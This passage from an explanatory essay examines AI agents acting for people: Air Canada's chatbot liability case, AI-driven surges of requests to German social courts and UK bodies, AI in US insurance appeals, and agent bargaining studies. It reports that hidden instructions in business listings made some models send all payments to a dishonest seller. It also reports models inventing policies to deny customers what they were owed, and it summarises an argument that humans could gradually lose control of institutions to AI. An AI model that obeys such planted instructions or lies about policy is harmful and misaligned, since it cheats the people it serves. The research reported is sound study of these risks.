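The same principle can bind an institution to what its own software tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, a passenger in British Columbia whose grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a traveller could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week of asking the chatbot, but the airline refused.

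Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and a customer had no reason to trust one part more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

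Air Canada lost because of negligent misrepresentation, not because its chatbot had made a contract. Negligent misrepresentation is a careless, inaccurate statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it. Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on the terms of its tariff without producing them and giving no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with a clear warning beside the chat window might do better, though it would still have to explain why it offered customers answers they should not trust.

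Similarly, the British Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

It is reasonable to hold Air Canada to its chatbot's answer more strictly than the tenant to the agent's order. The airline could test its chatbot against its own fare rules before customers used it and spread the cost of errors over many sales, while the tenant can do neither. But an institution should not have to honour everything a customer extracts from its software. If the tenant talked the retailer's chatbot into offering a heater for £1, the tenant would know that the retailer did not intend this, and Article 8 would protect the retailer. Moffatt,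 by contrast, received a plausible answer and had no reason to doubt it.

### Acts that a person must perform

Some acts have no legal effect unless a particular person performs them. Article 5 of UNCITRAL's model law does not override such requirements, because it rules out only the objection that no human was involved, and other laws may still require a human to be involved.

Wills are the clearest example. In England, the person making the will must sign it, or direct someone else to sign it in their presence, before two witnesses. The tenant's agent could draft every word, but it could not complete the will while the tenant was at work. The witnesses help to show that the person wanted the will and was not under pressure, which the person will not be alive to confirm if the will is disputed after their death. UETA and the E-SIGN Act do not cover the making of wills. Some US states accept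 electronic wills, but these still need the person's own signature or one made at that person's direction. The rule does not single out AI, because a human attorney acting under an English power of attorney cannot make a will for someone either.

Marriage also depends on a free choice made at a particular moment. In England, both partners must attend and declare their consent before witnesses. If an agent reported the tenant's consent instead, the registrar could not check for coercion.

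Sworn evidence is also personal because a witness vouches for each fact from their own knowledge or belief and can go to prison for lying. The tenant could let an agent draft a statement about the broken heating, but only the tenant knows how cold the flat was. If the agent swore the statement, the court would have nobody to cross-examine or punish. United's rule that passengers must personally answer for their baggage has a similar basis.

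Many official forms fall between these cases and an ordinary purchase. The council might ask the tenant to declare that the income figures in an application for heating help are true. An agent can collect the figures and fill in the form, but the declaration is useful only if the tenant has read it. The council therefore has good reason to require the tenant to confirm the figures personally, but this doesn't justify making the tenant type them.

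## How public bodies handle AI-assisted requests

The council usually can't ignore the tenant's objection just because AI wrote it, whereas a shop can turn down the tenant's order. Many public bodies must deal with any request that meets certain legal conditions, which rarely concern how the person wrote it. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, have to investigate the facts themselves whatever the claimant files. The German judges' association NRV (2026) points out that judges must examine AI-written arguments carefully too, even though some are irrelevant or invented.

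### What a UK authority may refuse

British government departments and agencies received 94,526 freedom-of-information requests in 2025, up from 83,041 in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). The Information Commissioner's Office thinks AI "may explain" the increase. It published guidance for authorities in May 2026 and stressed in its announcement, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), that the law has not changed.

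Suppose the tenant wants to know how many applications for heating help the council refused last winter. An AI drafts the request, adds a demand for every related email since 2015 and cites a ruling that doesn't exist. The council can't reject the request because an AI drafted it. The ICO compares AI to social media, which people can now generally use to make a valid request, even though nobody had it in mind when the law took effect in 2005. The false citation doesn't make the request invalid either, since people also make mistakes without AI.

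The council may tell the tenant that the ruling doesn't exist and ask what the tenant wants to know. mySociety notes that asking for clarification restarts the 20 working days an authority has to reply, so the AI's additions could delay the tenant's answer. If finding all the emails would cost more than the legal limit, the council may refuse, but it must help the tenant narrow the request, probably to the one figure the tenant originally wanted.

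An authority may also refuse repeated or "vexatious" requests. The ICO's examples include requests meant only to disrupt its work, requests that reopen matters it has already closed, and large numbers of related requests from a group running a campaign. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* observes that the ICO's tests for vexatious requests concern their burden, motive and value, not how someone produced them. An authority could still mistake separate requests for a campaign. If 40 tenants in one block ask the same chatbot about the same refusal, they may send nearly identical letters without having spoken to each other.

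Scotland has its own information commissioner, who takes a harder line on appeals. The commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* warns that appeals are more likely to count as frivolous or vexatious if they appear largely machine-generated or contain invented material. Invented material is a fair reason for suspicion, but machine-generated prose is a weaker one, because someone who struggles to write may depend on AI to make a serious complaint.

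The same law applies to the council's own use of AI. If its staff use a chatbot for work, the tenant can request the prompts they typed and the chatbot's answers.

### The evidence for agentic flooding

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Their August 2026 paper is the broadest survey of the problem so far.

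They looked at 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and justice, in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might have flooded. Other model runs then gathered evidence on most of these and criticised it, and a human reviewer decided which cases to keep. Each case had to meet three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make this particular service cheaper to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
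- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed that change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, fewer than one in 25 of the services proposed. The third criterion excluded the most. Of the 84, 19 involved justice and legal services, 10 regulatory complaints, and 9 benefits.

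| What Schmitz and colleagues found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests became longer or more complex | 76 | 90% |
| The number of requests rose | 50 | 60% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |
| Officials themselves attributed the change to AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources did | 26 | 31% |
| The government introduced AI tools in response | 21 | 25% |
| The government added friction | 14 | 17% |
| The government made small changes to the service | 13 | 15% |

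The survey can't show that AI caused these surges, and it does not claim to. It included a case only if someone had already blamed AI, and it did not collect cases where people used AI just as much but demand stayed flat. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The searches were in English, so they may have missed cases in other languages.

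Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation requires many separate bodies in different countries to have made the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the bodies are less independent than they look. Officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and short-staffed offices have an incentive to blame something outside their control. However, the survey probably misses many real cases, because AI use is hard to spot in a structured form.

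As of August, the survey had found no sign of agents navigating government websites and submitting requests on their own. German accounts from later in the autumn still describe people who upload an official decision to a chatbot and file what it writes. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots came out after the survey, and officials may not recognise when one of them has submitted an application. Autonomous submission could therefore become common well before officials notice it.

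### Courts, information requests, consultations and property tax

Germany's social courts are the best-documented case. Claimants pay no court fees, don't owe the other side's costs if they lose, and don't need a lawyer. Many couldn't find one anyway. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, told taz in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* about a claimant who had asked 25 lawyers for help without success.

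The figures below come from Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) and Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). An urgent application asks the court for a quick provisional decision, for instance when someone has no money for rent.

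| Courts | Period, against a year earlier | Cases | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 2025 | 17,067 to 20,330 (+19%) | Included in cases |
| Hesse | First quarter of 2026 | 4,193 to 6,138 (+46%) | Included in cases |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2025 | 60,671 to 66,308 (+9%), lawsuits only | – |
| Duisburg | 2025 | 9,570 to 10,850 (+13%) | 705 to 1,080 (+53%) |
| Lower Saxony | First half of 2026 | 11,685 to 14,120 (+21%), lawsuits only | 1,495 to 3,083 (+106%) |

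Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some German social courts in 2025. Total caseloads in these reports rose much less that year, so the figure may refer to urgent applications.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the new cases involve AI. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people seldom label AI-written documents, so the court relies on its judges' impressions. Hesse's courts also point to a weak economy and rising living costs. In Duisburg, lawsuits over basic income support rose by 1% in 2025, while urgent applications in the same field rose by 45%. Judges there noticed that many of the urgent applications came from people without lawyers, mostly in the second half of the year. AI fits this pattern better than a weak economy does, although people in sudden hardship are also more likely to file urgently.

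The length of the documents is itself a problem. Hamburg's justice minister, Anna Gallina, described 80-page applications where one or two pages would have been enough, according to taz's *Justizministerkonferenz in Hamburg*. Judges have to read them closely because some of the content is sound. When judges in Hesse ask a question, they often get another long AI-written document that answers only part of the question and contains new errors.

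There is less evidence from other German courts. In May, the federal government said in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026) that it had no reliable figures showing a recent rise in AI-written documents in those courts. In November, however, an official from Lower Saxony described lawsuits of several hundred pages against the broadcasting fee.

Australia's federal government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. mySociety points to Australian reporting as a reason to doubt that AI is the direct cause of such increases in requests. The government's explanation deserves some suspicion, because a fee would also reduce awkward questions from journalists and political opponents.

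Japan's public consultation on its national energy plan drew more responses, and more complex ones. The authorities blocked some submissions by internet address and dismissed others in batches. Dismissing copies of the same argument together is reasonable in a consultation, since officials learn nothing new from the hundredth copy. A court couldn't dismiss a hundred claims together this way if each claimant needed their own decision. Blocking an address is cruder, because it can also shut out other people who share the connection, such as at a library.

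In the Netherlands, owners can object to the value their municipality puts on their home for tax purposes, and commercial firms file objections for them. Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among the more serious cases because a successful one is worth money and the difficulty of writing one used to limit how many were filed. A recent reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. This is better targeted than a charge on every objection because it removes a reason to file in bulk while still letting owners object if they think the valuation is wrong.

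### How a backlog grows

A fairly modest rise in requests can cause long delays. In this invented example, a council office can handle 100 objections a week and normally receives 90. AI makes objections easier to write, and arrivals rise to 135. The office now falls behind by 35 a week. In general, once arrivals exceed capacity, the number waiting after $n$ weeks is

$$B_n = B_0 + n(A - C)$$

where $B_0$ is the number waiting at the start, $A$ is weekly arrivals and $C$ is weekly capacity.

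Longer objections can cause a backlog even if the number of objections stays the same. If each one takes a quarter longer to read and answer, staff who could handle 100 a week can handle only 80.

| Invented scenario | Arrivals a week | Capacity a week | Waiting after 26 weeks | Delay for a new objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 100 | 0 | None |
| More objections | 135 | 100 | 910 | About 9 weeks |
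| Longer objections | 90 | 80 | 260 | About 3 weeks |
| More and longer | 135 | 80 | 1,430 | About 18 weeks |

The backlog would also remain long after the surge ended. If arrivals in the second scenario fell back to 90 a week after six months, the backlog would shrink by only 10 requests a week and take 91 weeks to clear.

Courts handle urgent requests first, so delays are spread less evenly across cases. In Hesse, the average urgent application took 1.2 months in 2025, down from 1.5 in 2024, but the average lawsuit took 20.7 months, up from 20. The courts there closed almost 8% more cases than the year before and still ended the year with more pending. In Duisburg, the average lawsuit became shorter, but such averages usually cover only finished cases, so they can improve while the number of unfinished cases grows.

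A court's workload depends on staffing as much as demand. The Duisburg court received about 10% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2020, but new cases per full-time judge rose from 362 to 369 because it had lost the equivalent of almost four full-time judges. AI may well have caused the latest rise in cases, but the court would have coped more easily with its 2020 staffing.

### Abuse or demand that friction had suppressed

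Most of the cases Schmitz and colleagues found involve ordinary people acting in good faith, but some involve people using AI to cheat or disrupt. In Brazil, people sought disability benefits with fake medical certificates made by AI, and in the US, organised campaigns challenged voters' registrations in bulk.

People who use AI to complain may have had reason to complain all along but lacked the time or skill. Demand can rise without AI when a service becomes easier to use. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, residents reported 33% more problems. Governments sometimes count on people not asking. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so it could run short of money if everyone entitled to benefits claimed them.

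The longer record in Hesse gives this reading some support. Hesse's social courts received 4,927 cases about basic income support in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. That increase was unusually fast, but the total was not unusually high, since the same courts received 6,793 such cases in 2016, before ChatGPT existed.

The success rate would be a better test, because it should hold steady as numbers rise if AI mainly helps people with good cases, and fall if AI encourages hopeless ones. Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, calls the success rate of AI-written urgent applications "extremely low". Across Hesse, applicants fully won 10% of the urgent cases that judges decided by order in 2025, and partly won another 6%. Those figures don't separate AI-written applications from others. They also leave out almost half of urgent cases, which ended in other ways, including settlements and the agency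 giving in.

Even if only a small share of applications succeed, that can mean many people in need get help. Lower Saxony's courts received 1,588 more urgent applications in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If one in ten of the extra applications succeeded, about 160 people would have received help they might otherwise have gone without. The other 1,400 or so applications would have failed, and dealing with them would have delayed everyone else's cases.

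On this evidence, the surge in German courts seems to come mostly from honest people with weak cases, and from some with good ones, so "abuse" is the wrong word for it. Fuchsloch thinks the false hopes AI creates may be the biggest problem. Claimants who lose tend to blame the court rather than the chatbot, and then ask the chatbot how to appeal.

### Choosing a response

Governments responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, often with little more than advice on using AI. Nobody has measured how well these responses worked. The ratings below are therefore based on experience with earlier surges and on how each measure operates.

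| Response | Speed | Likely effect | Effect on poorer applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast, unless the law must change | Fewer requests, but no shorter | Severe without exemptions |
| Caps on requests per person | Fast if the office knows who is asking | Stops repeat senders, but not many people sending one each | Small for most |
| Identity checks | Fast only if a system exists | Makes caps enforceable and false names harder to use | Hard on people without documents or a suitable phone |
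| Closing online channels | Fast | Large drop in requests | Severe for people who are ill, far away or at work |
| Redesign, including short forms | Weeks for a form, years for a new system | Shorter and clearer requests | Good if the form is simple and help is available |
| More staff | Months or years | Reliable, but expensive | Good |
| AI processing | Months for a narrow tool | Probably large | Depends on its errors and how easily people can reach a human |

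In Germany, the presidents of the state social courts proposed a €15 fee for each urgent application, to make people consider whether their case is urgent. The state justice ministers disagreed about it in November and asked a working group for proposals by February. Only the federal parliament could introduce the fee.

Supporters of court fees can point out that other German courts already charge them and provide legal aid for people who can't afford them. Hesse's courts add that fees would raise lawyers' pay, so more lawyers might take these cases, keep the documents short and talk clients out of hopeless ones. Deutschlandfunk reports in *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026) that the welfare association VdK says access to justice must not depend on money and wants more staff and better technology instead. *Neue Gebühr für die Klage beim Sozialgericht?*, on a website for benefit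 claimants, describes a woman in Leipzig with €18 left in her account, most of which would go to a €15 fee.

The objection to the fee is strong because urgent applications often come from people who have run out of money. The fee would sort applicants by what they can afford, which is unrelated to whether they have a good case, and it wouldn't make their letters shorter.

Jens Blüggel, who heads the higher social court in North Rhine-Westphalia, suggests waiving the fee for people who apply at the court in person. That would steer them towards the offices where social court staff already turn spoken complaints into proper applications for free. A person too ill to travel would still have to pay, but Frankfurt's social court is testing the same service by video, which could solve this. Courts could advertise the free help and offer simple forms, as Lower Saxony does, before they charge anyone.

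A page limit deals more directly with long AI-written letters. The VdK proposes a limit of a few pages, like those at some European courts, according to Bindra in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*. A chatbot can easily keep to such a limit. Courts would need to allow longer documents in complicated cases, and they shouldn't reject an application that is someone's only chance of emergency help because it runs a page over.

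Digital identity is the measure Schmitz and colleagues most recommend preparing in advance, because it lets an office enforce caps and fill in details it already holds. It would have done little about the German surge, where the difficulty is that many real people are sending long documents. Offices can also use AI themselves. Baden-Württemberg plans to test an assistant that organises and summarises documents in selected social courts from 2027, with a human judge still deciding each case.

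The best redesigns remove the need for some requests. WhatDoTheyKnow, mySociety's website for information requests, publishes each request and its answer, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* also warns against treating the number of letters as a measure of public feeling, because AI makes that number almost meaningless. Residents would have less reason to generate objections if a planning office announced that it had stopped counting them.

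In the tenant's case, the council could go further and award heating help automatically to households whose income it already knows. Fewer people would then have a refusal to challenge. But this takes money, shared data and often new legislation. Schmitz and colleagues expect many governments to choose fees and similar barriers once a surge arrives, because by then no other measures will be quick enough.

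## When both sides use AI

Some governments have responded to surges of AI-assisted requests with their own AI tools. US health insurance has gone further, with patients, doctors and insurers all using AI in disputes with one another. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers used AI for some part of their operations. Executives at nearly every major insurer have told Wall Street analysts that AI coverage decisions would help save money, according to Norman and Tahir's *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that the same kind of AI can help patients and their doctors appeal.

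### One refused operation

US insurers often pay for a treatment only if they have approved it in advance, a step called prior authorization. ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (2026) describes an eight-year-old with repeated ear infections whose doctor requested approval to remove the adenoids and place ear tubes. The insurer refused, although the medical records documented the infections well. Suppose an AI system recommended this refusal and the child's parents use an AI agent to contest it.

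| Step | What AI can do | Who sees the case |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor asks for approval | Draft the request from the medical record | The doctor |
| The insurer checks the request | Compare it with the coverage rules and approve it | Possibly nobody |
| The insurer refuses | Recommend or make the refusal | A nurse or doctor, where the law or the insurer requires one |
| The insurer explains its decision | Write the letter and check that it is complete | Possibly nobody at the insurer |
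| The parents appeal | Write the appeal and send it | The parents, if they read it first |
| The insurer replies | Summarise the appeal and draft the reply | A health professional, if the appeal is about medical need |
| An outside organisation reviews the case | Organise the file | An independent reviewer |

*CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated healthcare administration, describes the usual procedure for these steps. An insurer's nurse can approve a request, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. A patient who is refused can appeal to an independent reviewer and then to an outside organisation.

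Whether a person reviews a case before an insurer refuses coverage depends partly on the state. California requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to decide any refusal based on medical need, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI for Prior Authorization Appeals*. The Lowdown Blog (2025) reports that Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas forbid insurers to let AI alone make such refusals. Jude Odu, who once worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals department, says in Paul's interview *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* (2026) that insurers have handed the job "almost 100%" to AI, but gives no figures to support this. Odu also recalls that staff previously discussed a case for maybe 30 seconds before the medical director refused it, so a person's involvement did not guarantee much scrutiny.

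For the appeal, the parents could use Claimable, a company whose language model writes appeal letters using insurance law, past rulings and medical research. Claimable also sends the letter to the insurer, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

A federal rule requires employers' health plans to consult a health professional about any appeal that depends on medical judgment. But an insurer can also reject an appeal because of a missing form or a missed deadline, and the rule doesn't require anyone to read those appeals. AI-written requests may be especially prone to such rejections. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found that 135 letters written by language models were strong on clinical content but weak on administrative details. An insurer's system could therefore reject the ear operation on a technicality without anyone but the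 parents reading the exchange.

Subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group have filed patents for software that would automate both sides, writing the request, approving or refusing it, appealing a refusal and reviewing the appeal. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which is highly critical of insurers, acknowledges that patents do not show that anyone uses the technology.

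### Cheaper requests and cheaper refusals

When a patient gives up on a valid claim, the insurer keeps the money. Suppose a valid claim is worth $V$, a share $a$ of refused patients appeal, and a share $p$ of those appeals succeed. By refusing the claim instead of paying it, the insurer gains on average

$$G = V(1 - ap) - r - ah$$

where $r$ is the cost of issuing a refusal and $h$ is the cost of handling an appeal. The invented figures below are for a valid claim of $400, with 80% of appeals succeeding.

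| Who uses AI | Patients who appeal | Cost of a refusal | Cost of handling an appeal | Insurer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $20 | $100 | $338 |
| Patients only | 90% | $20 | $100 | $2 |
| Both sides | 90% | $1 | $2 | $109 |

The first row resembles the record of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use. Their members appealed 11.5% of prior authorization refusals in 2024 and fully or partly won 80.7% of those appeals, IntuitionLabs reports. If only patients have AI, an unjustified refusal gains the insurer almost nothing. If the insurer also has AI, unjustified refusals become worthwhile again. Patients then have a reason to appeal every refusal, and the insurer has little reason to avoid refusals it expects to be overturned.

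One possible remedy is to make the insurer pay a penalty each time an appeal overturns a refusal. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of about $152 would eliminate the gain in the last row. Unlike a fee for appealing, it would not deter patients from appealing.

Real insurers gain less than the example implies, partly because US law makes most of them spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement. There is also little evidence of an actual spiral. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in a programme called WISeR, which covers only services that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse. The programme has brought delays and backlogs. One contractor in Washington state had approved 47% of the requests it decided by 30 March, according to the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance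 Will Cover Your Care* reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023, but a lower rate is not surprising for the services WISeR covers.

The number of appeals could still grow a great deal, because about half or more of refusals go unchallenged. PYMNTS reports that fewer than 1% of patients appeal denied claims. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, cites a survey of more than 4,500 privately insured adults in which about half of those who reported a refusal had appealed. People probably remember refusals that mattered to them and forget small billing disputes, which would explain part of the difference.

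### What effort used to show

A patient who spent two evenings writing an appeal showed that the treatment mattered to them and that they thought they had a good case, but a letter that an agent wrote in ten seconds doesn't show either.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100 patients, half of whom have good cases. Without AI, 20 patients with good cases and 5 with weak ones appeal, so 80% of appeals deserve to succeed. With agents, 45 from each group appeal, and the share falls to 50%. The insurer can no longer learn much from the fact that someone appealed. But more people with good cases also appeal (25 more in this example), as with the surge in Germany's social courts.

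Effort was also a biased signal of how strong a person's case was. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents as patients' advocates, notes that patients in households with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a refusal. This is probably due more to a lack of spare time and confidence than to weak cases.

A detailed explanation from an insurer is also weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody studied the file. Since 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to give a specific reason for refusing a request, but a language model can write a plausible reason for any refusal, whether or not it was the real one.

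Facts that someone else can confirm are a better signal than effort. *BABA-Bench* describes an agent that must get a patient a new walker. It must find out which plan pays, obtain a prescription and get the patient's permission, and each fact must come from a party that can confirm it. The agent fails if it gets the walker by an invalid route. For the ear operation, a signed record from the doctor's own system showing the infections would be better evidence for the insurer than a well-written letter.

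### When one agent is better than the other

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and homes. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two small Qwen models. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew an estimated wholesale price. The buyer was instructed to get the lowest price and stay within a budget. Each pair bargained over 50 products at five budgets, for up to 30 rounds.

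Zhu and colleagues then compared unequal pairs of agents with a pair that both used DeepSeek-R1. Weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and earned 6.9% to 14.1% less when they sold to it. These figures come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average payment was above $1.4 million, so expensive homes must largely determine the results. At these rates, a buyer using a weaker model would pay less than £2 extra for the tenant's £80 heater.

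A buyer could lose much more if its agent ignored the budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and GPT-4.1 in 2.2%. The problem was worst when the budget was so low that the agent should have walked away. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price, although GPT-4.1, o3 and the DeepSeek models never did. A bank that checks the limit in a delegation credential could stop an agent from exceeding the budget but not from overpaying within it.

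Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

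For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same one to the same buyer for $65. The participants barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

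The seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but the two mattered about equally in Anthropic's study. This is probably partly because the sellers in the earlier study had private information about costs, as a shop would, whereas Anthropic's employees were trading second-hand goods as equals. The employees had also volunteered and were trading with colleagues, so a commercial market might well produce larger gaps.

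Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. However, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which results varied substantially depending on who delegated to the agent. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that even the most advanced models of the time still showed biases in bargaining.

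Newer models also differ in what they choose when nobody is bargaining with them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. More capable models chose more consistently, but they did not all have the same preferences. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while the small Phi-4 Mini averaged $393 on the same choices. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one extra point in a hotel's review score, while its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, would pay $500 more. A user who switches to a cheaper version of the same model may therefore get an agent with quite different preferences.

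A price can be negotiated, but the child's right to an operation should depend only on the medical facts and the insurer's rules. If two families with the same facts get different answers because one has a better agent, the insurer has decided one of the cases wrongly.

### How errors and manipulation spread

KFF notes that AI now writes summaries of patients' visits, which automatically enter their medical records and move between systems. If a summary leaves out two of the child's infections, the doctor's software may repeat the error in the request, the insurer's system may refuse the operation because of it, and the parents' agent may base its appeal on the same incomplete record. Mello and colleagues warn that AI can also reinforce past patterns of unjust refusals.

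The other side can also mislead an agent on purpose. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Magentic Marketplace*, is a simulated market where customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The benefit to customer $i$ from deal $j$ is

$$U_{ij} = V_iF_{ij} - P_j$$

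where $V_i$ is what the order is worth to the customer, $P_j$ is the price, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the deal includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three best matches. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices.

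Bansal and colleagues then let businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely resisted these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. Hidden instructions often led those three models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

Stronger models have overcome some of these weaknesses. Kireyev found five models that chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, but all five were small or old. But order still matters. In October, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more a seller can charge by adding a marketing claim, found a strong bias towards the first option. In *Toolflation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose between software tools that other AI agents were selling. The selling agents spontaneously tailored their descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, which distorted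 the market.

An institution's agent may also lie to a customer's agent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 112 customer service cases in eight fields, one of which was health insurance. The researchers first checked that the model knew what the company owed the customer, then gave it a business reason to refuse without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several fields. Most lied substantially more when the researchers told them to. In five of the eight fields, the most common lie was an invented policy.

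The customer in these tests was also an AI agent. It could look up the real policy, but it was less likely to do so if it trusted the company. The parents' agent should therefore check any rule the insurer's system cites against the policy itself before telling the parents to give up. Companies can also reduce the problem by training their models for honesty, which lowered the rate of lying.

### Whether institutions would stop responding to people

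When an insurer replaces its nurses with software, it loses people who might have objected to an unfair rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that if AI replaces people throughout society, humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
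2. People keep these systems responsive deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need human work and cooperation.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company can use its wealth to shape the laws that govern it.
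6. If many systems drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to influence outcomes or command resources, and perhaps even the means to survive.

The fourth premise fits health insurance well, because insurers can already profit from refusing valid claims. As evidence for the second premise, Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is a partial counterexample because it stayed democratic after oil made it rich, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

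The third premise is less certain, because an insurer with no human staff would still need customers to pay premiums. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that most customers earn that money by working, so they too would lose influence if AI took their jobs. The sixth premise is the most speculative, because it assumes that the drift continues for a long time and nobody manages to reverse it.

One reply is that the law can make an institution respond to people it doesn't need. An insurer must meet decision deadlines and accept outside review whether or not it employs any nurses. But people currently write, interpret and enforce the law, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work, so the reply is strongest where people still run the courts and regulators.

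People could also keep some influence by owning AI companies through shares, pension funds or the state, which would give them an income after their jobs disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy this way but think that they could still lose their say over how the economy develops. Share ownership would also do little for the child who needs the operation, because an insurer's shareholders profit when it pays for less care. A mutual insurer has less of this conflict because it belongs to its policyholders.

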